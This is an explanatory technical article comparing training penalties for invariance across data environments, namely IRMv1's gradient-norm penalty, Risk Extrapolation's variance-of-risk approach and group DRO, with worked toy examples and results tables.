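# Training penalties for invariance across environments: gradient-norm, variance-of-risk and calibration penalties compared

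## Environments, invariance and training penalties

An invariance penalty is a term added to a machine-learning model's training loss that grows when the model's predictions depend on relationships that differ between sources of training data. It is meant to make the model work on sources absent from training, such as a new hospital or a differently worded prompt. The gradient-norm penalty of Invariant Risk Minimization (IRMv1) measures whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in some source. The variance-of-risk penalty of Risk Extrapolation (V-REx) measures how unequal the average losses are across sources. Calibration penalties, such as CLOvE, measure the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies within each source.

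### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network learns to classify photographs by their background, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. Low training error does not expose this shortcut because the network memorizes the few training photographs that contradict it, as co-author David Lopez-Paz explains in a later essay, *Against All Likelihood* (2026).

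Suppose now that the photographs come from two countries. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on green pasture 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. To make the numbers complete, let camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and let half of each country's photographs show cows. Each country is an *environment*: one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

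$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim P_e}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example.

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the pooled data. If both countries contribute the same number of photographs, the background matches the animal in 85% of the pool, so a rule that uses only the background misclassifies 15% of the photographs. In a third country, where the background matches 10% of the time, the same rule misclassifies 90%.

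The background is a *spurious feature*, an input whose relationship with the label changes from one environment to another. A feature can be non-causal without being spurious. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting lung cancer from hospital records. Smoking causes the disease. Infections that show up on a chest X-ray are symptoms of it, but they look the same in every hospital, so a predictor can safely use them too. Only the marks that technicians put on X-rays are spurious, because they vary by hospital.

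The background can be distinguished from the animal's shape because it matches the animal 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. If it matched 85% of the time in both, comparing the countries would not separate the two features. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, make the same point about text classifiers: when the two training environments are statistically identical, IRM reduces to ERM. Shuffling the data, which is common practice, discards the differences between environments.

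Training for the worst environment instead of the average one does not help much. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a predictor that minimizes the largest training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. The background is useful in both countries, so it stays useful under any such weighting. What one actually wants is a low value of

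$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R_e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ includes environments that supplied no training data. That quantity is unobservable, and invariance across the training environments serves as a stand-in for it.

### Two strengths of invariance

Write $\Phi(X)$ for the *representation*, meaning whatever the model extracts from the input before it predicts. It can be a long list of numbers or just the prediction itself. Full invariance requires that the label have the same distribution, given the representation, in every environment:

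$$P_e(Y \mid \Phi(X) = h) = P_{e'}(Y \mid \Phi(X) = h) \quad \text{for all } e, e'.$$

Put differently, once $\Phi(X)$ is known, learning which environment an example came from says nothing more about its label. The weaker form equates only the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h] \quad \text{for all } e, e'.$$

A representation that keeps only the background fails both conditions, because a green photograph shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. When $\Phi(X)$ is the prediction, a predictor that meets the weaker condition is called an *invariant predictor*.

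IRM requires a single classifier on top of the representation to be optimal in every environment. Under squared error or cross-entropy, this is equivalent to the weaker form of invariance. The best prediction given $\Phi(X) = h$ is the conditional expectation of the label, so one classifier can be optimal everywhere exactly when those expectations agree across environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof, which assumes that the classifier can be any function. The practical version of IRM drops this condition.

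For a yes/no label, requiring the same conditional expectation across environments is equivalent to requiring the same conditional distribution. If the label is coded as 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. This is why Lopez-Paz can state that IRM with cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers reduces to full conditional independence.

With a numerical label, the expected label given the model's prediction can be the same in every environment even when the label's distribution differs. Suppose a model predicts a five-day hospital stay for a group of patients. In one hospital, these patients all stay between four and six days; in another, some leave after one day and others after two weeks, but the average is still five. The expectations are equal, but the label is not independent of the environment given the prediction. Patel (2026),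 in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, therefore calls equality of expectations a first-moment condition, strictly weaker than independence. Wald and colleagues use an intermediate condition for regression, in which the model outputs a variance as well as a mean, and both must match the true values in each environment.

A weaker condition can be an advantage. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow label noise to differ between environments, because noise levels vary in real problems and do not change the optimal prediction rule. Krueger and colleagues (2020), who propose a rival method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, concede that matching only expectations helps IRM when some environments are inherently noisier than others.

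Both conditions, however, compare environments only at values $h$ that occur in each of them. A representation that takes entirely different values in the two countries satisfies both conditions by default, because there is nothing to compare. Patel notes that invariance is meaningful only where the environments overlap.

A classifier can also satisfy the invariance requirement without learning anything by ignoring the input. In the example above, a classifier that answers "50% cow" to every photograph is perfectly invariant because half of the photographs in each country show cows. Patel shows that a constant representation is fully invariant exactly when the overall distribution of the label is the same in every environment, so this classifier would fail if 30% of the photographs showed cows in one country and 60% in the other. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) conclude in *Environment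 Inference for Invariant Learning* that some other objective has to reward useful predictions. All three methods keep the ordinary loss alongside the invariance requirement for this purpose.

### Invariant causal prediction

The idea that causal relationships stay put while others move is an old one; the economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944 under the name "autonomy". Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). Given a target $Y$, a list of measured variables and data from several environments, ICP works as follows:

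1. For each subset of the variables, test whether one regression of $Y$ on that subset fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Report the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

If no environment interferes with $Y$ directly, the set of its true direct causes is invariant, so a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects that set at most 5% of the time. When the test keeps this set, it contains every variable ICP reports. ICP therefore has at least a 95% probability of reporting no false causes. However, it may report no variables at all, and with data from a single environment it has no basis for reporting any.

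The method takes the intersection of all the subsets that pass, instead of any one of them, because many subsets pass. Patel proves that if the environments disturb enough of the system, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of $Y$ and nothing downstream of $Y$. Adding an irrelevant variable to the direct causes therefore preserves invariance, and the set of direct causes differs from the other invariant subsets only in being the smallest. The tests are also harder to design correctly than the theory implies. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs wrongly rejected true invariances 49% and 100% of the time, against an intended rate of 5%.

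This method of searching through subsets of variables does not carry over to photographs. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, but the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 greyscale image have about $10^{236}$. Peters and colleagues remark that the computation needed for the brute-force search seems to grow super-exponentially with the number of variables. A faster search would not solve the problem, because no subset of pixels causes the label "cow". As Arjovsky and colleagues put it, causation happens between the real-world concepts that the camera captures, and a model has to construct those concepts from the pixels before we can test which of them are stable.

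### From a constraint to a penalty

Neural networks construct such concepts by gradient descent, which needs a smooth quantity to reduce rather than a test that passes or fails. Let $V(f)$ measure how badly a predictor violates the invariance requirement in the training environments, with $V(f) = 0$ when the requirement holds and $V(f) > 0$ otherwise. The constrained problem is

$$\min_f \sum_e R_e(f) \quad \text{subject to } V(f) = 0,$$

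and the penalized problem is

$$\min_f \sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda V(f).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ERM with equal weight on each environment. When $\lambda$ is very large, any noticeable violation increases the penalty term by more than it could reduce the ordinary loss, so the ordinary loss only affects the choice among predictors whose violation is close to zero.

A one-parameter example shows what happens at intermediate values of $\lambda$. Let $x$ be the weight that a model puts on a spurious feature, let the ordinary loss be $(x-1)^2$, which is lowest at $x = 1$, and let the violation be $x^2$. Minimizing $(x-1)^2 + \lambda x^2$ gives $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The weight is 1 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.1 at $\lambda = 9$ and 0.01 at $\lambda = 99$. It approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it. For IRM with a fixed linear classifier, Arjovsky and colleagues state that the penalized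 solutions likewise tend to the constrained ones as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They object that in non-convex problems there may be no coefficient that recovers the constrained solution. This objection has limited force here because they exempt classical methods that penalize the violation itself, as $V(f)$ does. But the exemption relies on the limit of large $\lambda$, and a run at one fixed $\lambda$ still trades off loss against violation. Their objection about tuning applies in full. One cannot tell from $\lambda$ how much violation the finished model will have, and $\lambda$ has no meaning apart from the scale of the loss. When they shrank a network to half its size, finding an acceptable coefficient took seven training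 runs.

Grunenwald and colleagues recently illustrated the trade-off with IRMv1. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model and tested it on reviews with no inserted name, with a helpful name and with a misleading one.

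| Training | Test accuracy, all reviews | Accuracy lost to a misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.739 | 0.186 |
| IRMv1, λ = 10 | 0.745 | 0.146 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 0.704 | 0.049 |

The moderate penalty improved both numbers a little. The strong one removed most of the reliance on names but lowered overall accuracy by 3.5 points compared with ERM. The last figure in the table makes the results look somewhat better than they are, since it averages over positive and negative reviews and opposite effects partly cancel. Still, the strong penalty did improve robustness, raising accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 0.574 under ERM to 0.671.

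### Two toy problems

Two small artificial data sets make it possible to check by hand which predictors each penalty accepts.

The *two-bit problem* comes from Kamath and colleagues. It strips down Colored MNIST, a test in which the label depends on the shape of a handwritten digit and the digit's red or green tint is a spurious clue. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and there are two inputs:

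- $X_1$ is $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment.
- $X_2$ is $Y$ with its sign flipped, independently, with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment.

$X_1$ corresponds to the digit's shape and $X_2$ to its color. The version closest to Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$ and training environments with $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $0.2$. The color then agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, while the shape agrees only 75% of the time, so the spurious feature predicts the label better in both training environments. At test time $\beta_e = 0.9$, and the color agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also study a version with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$, in which the shape predicts the label better than the color in both training environments.

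The *linear chain* is the first example in Arjovsky and colleagues, and its label is a number. With $N(0, v)$ for Gaussian noise of mean zero and variance $v$, each environment generates data in three steps:

$$X_1 = N(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1).$$

The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Both the spread of $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ differ between the environments. Given $X_1$, the mean of $Y$ is $X_1$ in both environments, but its variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other. $X_1$ therefore meets the weaker form of invariance but not the full form. ICP is unsuited to this problem because it compares the distributions of the errors, which differ even though $X_1$ is the true cause.

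ERM gives $X_2$ a large weight because it tracks $Y$ with an error variance of only 1. Arjovsky and colleagues allow an unseen environment in which $X_2$ is fixed at one million regardless of $Y$. In that environment, even a weight of 0.01 on $X_2$ shifts every prediction by 10,000.

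## The gradient-norm penalty of Invariant Risk Minimization

Fit the linear chain by least squares in each environment separately, and the coefficients show which input has a stable relationship with $Y$:

| Inputs used to predict $Y$ | Coefficients at $s = 10$ | Coefficients at $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

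Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. IRM trains for this kind of stability by seeking a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. ("Classifier" means the model's last layer, even when the label is a number.) Arjovsky and colleagues compare this to discovery in physics. A falling apple and an orbiting planet obey the same equation when described with the right variables, which is a reason to expect the equation to hold elsewhere.

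Arjovsky later proved, in the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), that invariance limits the expected loss in any environment. Suppose that the loss on a single example never exceeds $C$, that the expected training loss is at most $\delta_{ERR}$ at every value of the representation, and that the label's distribution given the representation differs by at most $\delta_{INV}$ between any two environments. Then the expected loss in any environment is at most $\delta_{ERR} + C\,\delta_{INV}$. With $C = 1$, a training loss of 0.25 and a discrepancy of 0.02, it cannot exceed 0.27. The bound is useful only if the discrepancy is small across all environments, including those without training data. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that enough sufficiently different training environments guarantee this.

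IRM allows the distribution of the inputs to vary between environments. Many methods for adapting a model to new data instead look for a representation whose distribution is the same in every environment. In the linear chain, this requirement would rule out $X_1$ because its spread differs between environments, even though it is the feature to keep.

The principle can also be too strict. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, modify the chain so that $Y$ has a second cause whose effect is $+1$ in some environments and $-1$ in others. IRM has to drop this cause because its relationship with $Y$ is not stable, even though it helps predict $Y$ wherever the sign of its effect is known. They propose grouping environments with the same sign and applying IRM within each group. But without side information, the work needed to find the right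 grouping grows exponentially with the number of environments.

### The two-level optimization problem

Write $w \circ \Phi$ for the predictor that first computes the representation $\Phi(X)$ and then applies the classifier $w$ to it. IRM is the constrained problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

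The objective is the ordinary loss. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar{w}$ on the same representation do better than $w$ in any single environment.

The problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. Checking one candidate representation $\Phi$ requires training a separate classifier to completion in each environment, then seeing whether a single $w$ matches the best loss in all of them. Any change to $\Phi$ changes those best classifiers, so the check has to be repeated. Gradient descent on $\Phi$ would also require computing how the best classifiers change with $\Phi$. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the problem as highly non-convex and difficult to solve.

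Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a differentiable penalty $\mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$. Their first candidate for $\mathbb{D}$ fails.

### From a distance to a gradient

Take a linear classifier and squared error, so that the prediction is $w^\top \Phi(X)$. Least squares then gives each environment's best classifier in closed form:

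$$w_e^* = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}_e\left[\Phi(X)\,Y\right].$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between the shared classifier $w$ and the optimal classifier $w_e^*$ for environment $e$, $\mathbb{D}_{dist} = \|w - w_e^*\|^2$. To test it, Arjovsky and colleagues use the representation $\Phi(X) = (X_1, cX_2)$ with the classifier $w = (1, 0)$. The number $c$ scales the spurious feature $X_2$, and the invariant solution is at $c = 0$.

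In the linear chain, the best coefficients for this representation are $1/(s+1)$ on the first component and $s/((s+1)c)$ on the second. If the representation shrinks $X_2$ by a factor of 100, its least-squares coefficient grows by a factor of 100. The distance between the best classifier and $(1, 0)$ therefore grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero. At exactly $c = 0$, however, the second component carries no information, so $(1, 0)$ is optimal and the distance is zero. The penalty is thus discontinuous at the desired solution, and gradient descent that starts at $c = 1$ would move away from it.

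The penalty also falls as $c$ grows, so minimizing it favors representations that amplify the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues say it approaches zero for large $c$. For the chain with $s = 10$ it levels off at 0.83, but it still wrongly decreases as $c$ grows. Heavy regularization of the least-squares fit did not fix either problem.

Their remedy is to undo the matrix inversion. The best classifier satisfies the *normal equations*, $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$, and one can penalize the amount by which $w$ violates them:

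$$\mathbb{D}_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\|\mathbb{E}_e\left[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}_e\left[\Phi(X)\,Y\right]\right\|^2.$$

In the same test, the first component of the violation is $s - s = 0$ and the second is $c(s - 2s) = -cs$, so the penalty is $c^2 s^2$. This is a parabola with its minimum at $c = 0$. With $s = 10$, the two candidates compare as follows:

| $c$ | Distance between classifiers, $\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ | Violation of the normal equations, $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ |
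|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties are zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. They behave differently near the optimum, and a training method that takes small steps depends on that behavior.

If training can adjust both $w$ and $\Phi$, it could still drive the penalty to almost nothing without making the model any more invariant. For example, dividing the representation by 100 and multiplying the classifier by 100 leaves every prediction and the ordinary loss unchanged, but reduces $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ by a factor of 10,000.

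Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ in advance. This loses no generality, because the inverse change to the representation offsets any invertible change to the classifier. One can therefore pick any nonzero vector for $w$ and search only for representations on which that vector is optimal in every environment. With $w$ fixed, rescaling $\Phi$ changes the predictions and so affects the ordinary loss.

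### Why a single number is enough

If any nonzero vector will do, we can choose $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The predictor then uses only the first component of the representation, so the other components seem superfluous. Theorem 4 in Arjovsky and colleagues shows that they are superfluous for linear models.

Let $\Phi$ be a matrix, so that the predictor is $v^\top X$ with $v = \Phi^\top w$, and treat each risk as a convex, differentiable function $R_e(v)$. The theorem states that $v$ comes from some representation and some classifier that is optimal on it in every environment if and only if

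$$v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

To prove this, suppose first that $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. Then the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero, so $\Phi \nabla R_e(v) = 0$. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives $v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0$. For the converse, suppose this condition holds, and take the one-component representation $v^\top X$ with the classifier $w = 1$. The derivative of the risk with respect to that classifier is $v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0$, and the risk is convex, so $w = 1$ is a minimum. Any predictor given by a multi-component representation and an optimal classifier can therefore also be given by a one-component representation and a classifier fixed at 1. Kamath and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for representations of any form. Under squared or logistic loss, linear classifiers with many inputs and scalar classifiers give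 exactly the same set of invariant predictors.

The quantity $v^\top \nabla R_e(v)$ is the rate at which the risk changes when one scales the whole predictor up or down. The condition therefore means that multiplying all the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not, to first order, reduce the risk in any environment.

For the linear chain, one can solve the condition completely. With $v = (v_1, v_2)$ it becomes

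$$v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + \left(2 + \tfrac{1}{s}\right)v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2 = 0,$$

an ellipse through the origin for each value of $s$. Subtracting the equation for $s = 20$ from the one for $s = 10$ leaves $v_2^2/20 = 0$, so $v_2$ must be zero, and $v_1$ is then either 0 or 1. The two ellipses meet only at the predictor that always answers zero and at $v = (1, 0)$, the causal one.

The last step extends the penalty beyond linear models and squared error. Scaling makes sense for any predictor $f$ and any differentiable loss, so Arjovsky and colleagues let the representation become the entire predictor and define

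$$\min_f \sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda \left(\left.\frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot f)\right|_{w = 1}\right)^2.$$

This is IRMv1. The number $w$ is a "dummy" classifier that training never updates. It exists only so that one can differentiate with respect to it. If the model has several outputs, such as one score per class, the same $w$ multiplies all of them. Because the penalty contains a derivative with respect to $w$, training requires a second round of differentiation, with respect to the model's parameters.

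### Computing the penalty by hand

With the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f - Y)^2$, differentiating $\frac{1}{2}(wf - Y)^2$ and setting $w = 1$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot f) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[(f(X) - Y)\, f(X)\right].$$

This is the average error weighted by the model's own output. Suppose a model gives the outputs 2, 1, −1 and −2 to four examples in environment A and to another four in environment B, and the labels are as follows:

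| Output $f$ | Label in A | $(f - Y)f$ in A | Label in B | $(f - Y)f$ in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| Mean | | 1 | | −1 |

The derivative is positive in A, where the outputs would fit best if multiplied by 0.6, and negative in B, where the best multiplier is 1.4. The two derivatives cancel on the pooled data, so rescaling this model would not lower the ordinary training loss. IRMv1 squares the two derivatives before adding them, so the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$.

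The same formula distinguishes the two features of the two-bit problem. In the version closest to Colored MNIST, a predictor $aX_2$ that uses only the color has the derivative $a^2 - 0.8a$ in one training environment and $a^2 - 0.6a$ in the other. Their nonzero roots are $a = 0.8$ and $a = 0.6$ respectively, so no nonzero weight makes both derivatives zero. A predictor $aX_1$ that uses only the shape has the derivative $a^2 - 0.5a$ in both environments, so the penalty is zero at $a = 0.5$.

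For a yes/no label coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the usual loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-fY})$, where $f$ is the log-odds of a positive label. Its derivative appears in the appendix of *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022):

$$\frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot f) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\frac{-f(X)\,Y}{1 + e^{f(X)Y}}\right].$$

Suppose a model outputs $f = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$, a probability of 75%, for each of four patients in a hospital. A patient with a positive label contributes $-1.099/4 = -0.275$ to the derivative, and a patient with a negative label contributes $1.099 \times 0.75 = 0.824$. If three of the four are positive, the contributions add up to $-0.824 + 0.824 = 0$, so the penalty is zero. If a second hospital has four patients with the same output but only two are positive, the mean derivative is $(-0.549 + 1.648)/4 = 0.275$, and the penalty is $0.275^2 = 0.075$. This derivative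 is positive because the model is too confident and a smaller output would lower the loss.

The logistic derivative has the same structure as the squared-loss one. If $p$ is the predicted probability and the label $Y$ is coded as 0 or 1, each example contributes $(p - Y)f$, an error times an output. In both cases, the penalty depends on the errors in an environment only through a single weighted average.

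Constants in the loss affect the penalty too. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code uses squared error without the factor of one half, which doubles the loss and quadruples the penalty, so a given $\lambda$ is effectively twice as strong. The code also multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 but does not scale the penalty, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

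Neural networks train on small random batches of data, and squaring the derivative measured on one batch overestimates the penalty on average. The measured derivative equals the true derivative plus sampling noise, and the square of that noise does not average out to zero.

In environment A, the four examples have derivatives 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the true penalty is the square of their mean, $1^2 = 1$. Squaring the derivative of one randomly drawn example gives 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Multiplying the derivatives of two independently drawn examples gives 4 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1, which matches the true penalty.

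Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the squared derivative by taking two independent mini-batches from the same environment, computing the derivative on each, and multiplying the results. The estimate is unbiased because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. Their code gets the two mini-batches by splitting a shuffled batch into its even-numbered and odd-numbered examples.

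The product can be negative even though the penalty it estimates is always non-negative. In the first hospital, one batch containing a positive patient and another containing the negative patient give a product of $-0.275 \times 0.824 = -0.226$. Plain gradient descent still works because the errors average out over many steps. The optimizer in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* accepts only non-negative losses, so the paper proposes either adding a large constant or multiplying negative estimates by a negative constant. It acknowledges that neither method rigorously recovers a non-negative estimate.

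Another option is to square each example's derivative before averaging, which needs only one batch. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) uses such a quantity and proves that it is an upper bound on the IRMv1 penalty. The bound can be loose. In the first hospital, the IRMv1 penalty is zero but the average squared derivative is 0.226, because each patient's label differs from the 75% prediction even when the prediction is right on average. Minimizing the bound therefore also penalizes ordinary randomness in the labels, which averages out in the IRMv1 penalty.

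Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the linear chain, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ have ten components each. They ran eight variants, which differed in whether a hidden variable influenced everything else, whether the inputs were visible directly or scrambled together, and where the noise varied. Each of three training environments supplied 1,000 samples. IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight variants, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP tended to reject most of the true causes along with the spurious inputs. These conditions favor IRMv1 because the data come from the same linear family that motivated its derivation.

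### Caveats in the original paper

Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the penalty is non-convex, so the result of training can depend on the initial parameters. They also point out that $v = 0$ always satisfies the condition in Theorem 4. A model that outputs zero for every input still outputs zero after any rescaling, so its penalty is zero in every environment.

The two problems compound each other, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose that a model for the linear chain has already discarded $X_2$ and predicts $bX_1$. The correct weight is $b = 1$. Over the two training environments, the IRMv1 objective with $\lambda = 1$ is, up to a constant,

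$$15(b - 1)^2 + 500\, b^2 (b - 1)^2.$$

The first term, the ordinary loss, has its only minimum at $b = 1$. The penalty is zero at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, with a hump in between. Their sum is lowest at $b = 1$ but has a second local minimum at $b = 0.032$, with a local maximum between them at $b = 0.468$. Gradient descent in small steps from any weight below 0.468 ends at 0.032, with a model that predicts almost nothing.

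One practical response is to begin with little or no penalty. The image experiments in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) follow the original IRM procedure in this respect, applying the large penalty, with $\lambda$ between 10,000 and 100,000, only after 190 training steps. In the one-weight example, this works if ordinary training has moved $b$ past the hump before the large penalty takes effect.

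Sometimes the only invariant solution is zero. For example, if $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero, the best linear predictor without an intercept is $0 \cdot X$ in every environment, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$. Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to work better with flexible models. For simple models, they suggest lowering $\lambda$ by cross-validation.

Their remaining caveat concerns the restriction to linear classifiers. The full IRM constraint compares $w$ with every possible function of the representation, whereas IRMv1 compares it only with multiples of itself. In the earlier example, a model outputs zero for everyone in hospitals where the average stay is five days. Its penalty is zero because no rescaling improves it. Adding five to every prediction would improve it a great deal, but IRMv1 does not test that change. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that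 the ordinary loss would eliminate this particular predictor, and that minimizing the loss generally drives the representation toward one on which the fixed classifier is optimal among all functions. They left open whether the loss and penalty together rule out all non-invariant predictors, and Kamath and colleagues later showed that they do not.

The gradient penalty does not extend easily to nonlinear classifiers, because a zero derivative guarantees a minimum only when the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters. This holds for linear classifiers under squared or logistic loss. With a nonlinear classifier, the derivative can also be zero at a saddle point, where the classifier is not optimal. Arjovsky's thesis calls the design of penalties for that case "a completely open research problem".

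In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) avoid the gradient penalty. They give each environment its own classifier, predict with the average of all the classifiers, and update the classifiers in turn, each to lower its own environment's risk. Changing any one classifier can move the average anywhere, so the process can settle only where the average is already optimal for every environment, which is the IRM constraint. The equivalence also holds for nonlinear classifiers, provided that the set of allowed classifiers includes their sums and multiples.

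## The variance-of-risk penalty of Risk Extrapolation

Risk Extrapolation (REx) compares environments only by their losses. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes that the changes a model meets after training will run in the same directions as the differences between its training environments, but may go further. In the Colored MNIST version of the two-bit problem, the color's agreement with the label falls from 90% in one training environment to 80% in the other. It could presumably fall further, and at test time it falls to 10%. A predictor with the same loss at 90% and 80% is a good candidate for having the same loss at 10%.

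### From mixtures to extrapolation

REx extends an older method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model to do well on the worst possible mixture of the training groups:

$$\max_{q_e \ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e = 1}\ \sum_e q_e R_e(f) = \max_e R_e(f).$$

The two sides are equal because an average cannot exceed its largest member, and a mixture can put all its weight on the worst group. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) describes one way to train for this objective, which multiplies each environment's weight by $e^{\eta R_e}$ after every step, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. This gradually shifts weight toward the environments with high losses.

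Group DRO can stop a model from relying on spurious features if the groups are chosen well. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues predicted hair color from photographs of celebrities and formed a group for each combination of hair color and gender. A model that infers dark hair from a male face is wrong about every blond man, so its loss in that group is very high. The method also needs a model that cannot memorize its training data, because group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, and memorization brings every group's training loss close to zero. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both had 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

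The environments of the two-bit problem are less revealing, because the color is helpful in both. With the misclassification rate as the loss, a rule that follows the color has a risk of 0.10 in one training environment and 0.20 in the other, while a rule that follows the shape has a risk of 0.25 in both. Group DRO minimizes the largest risk, so it selects the color rule, whose largest risk is 0.20 rather than 0.25.

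*Minimax REx* (MM-REx) lets the weights be negative, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{q_e \ge \lambda_{\min},\ \sum_e q_e = 1}\ \sum_e q_e R_e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R_e(f),$$

where $m$ is the number of environments. The closed form on the right follows from giving every environment the minimum weight and the worst one everything that is left over. For the color rule at $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, it gives $3 \times 0.20 - 0.30 = 0.30$. The worse environment has a weight of 2 and the better one a weight of −1.

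A risk is an average over the data distribution, so a weighted combination of risks equals the risk under the same combination of distributions. In this problem, two parts of the second training environment minus one part of the first give an environment in which the color agrees with the label 70% of the time. The color rule errs 30% of the time there, which matches the extrapolated figure.

| $\lambda_{\min}$ | Weights on the worse and better environment | Agreement of color in the extrapolated environment | Risk of color rule | Risk of shape rule |
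|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 1 and 0 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 2 and −1 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 8 and −7 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

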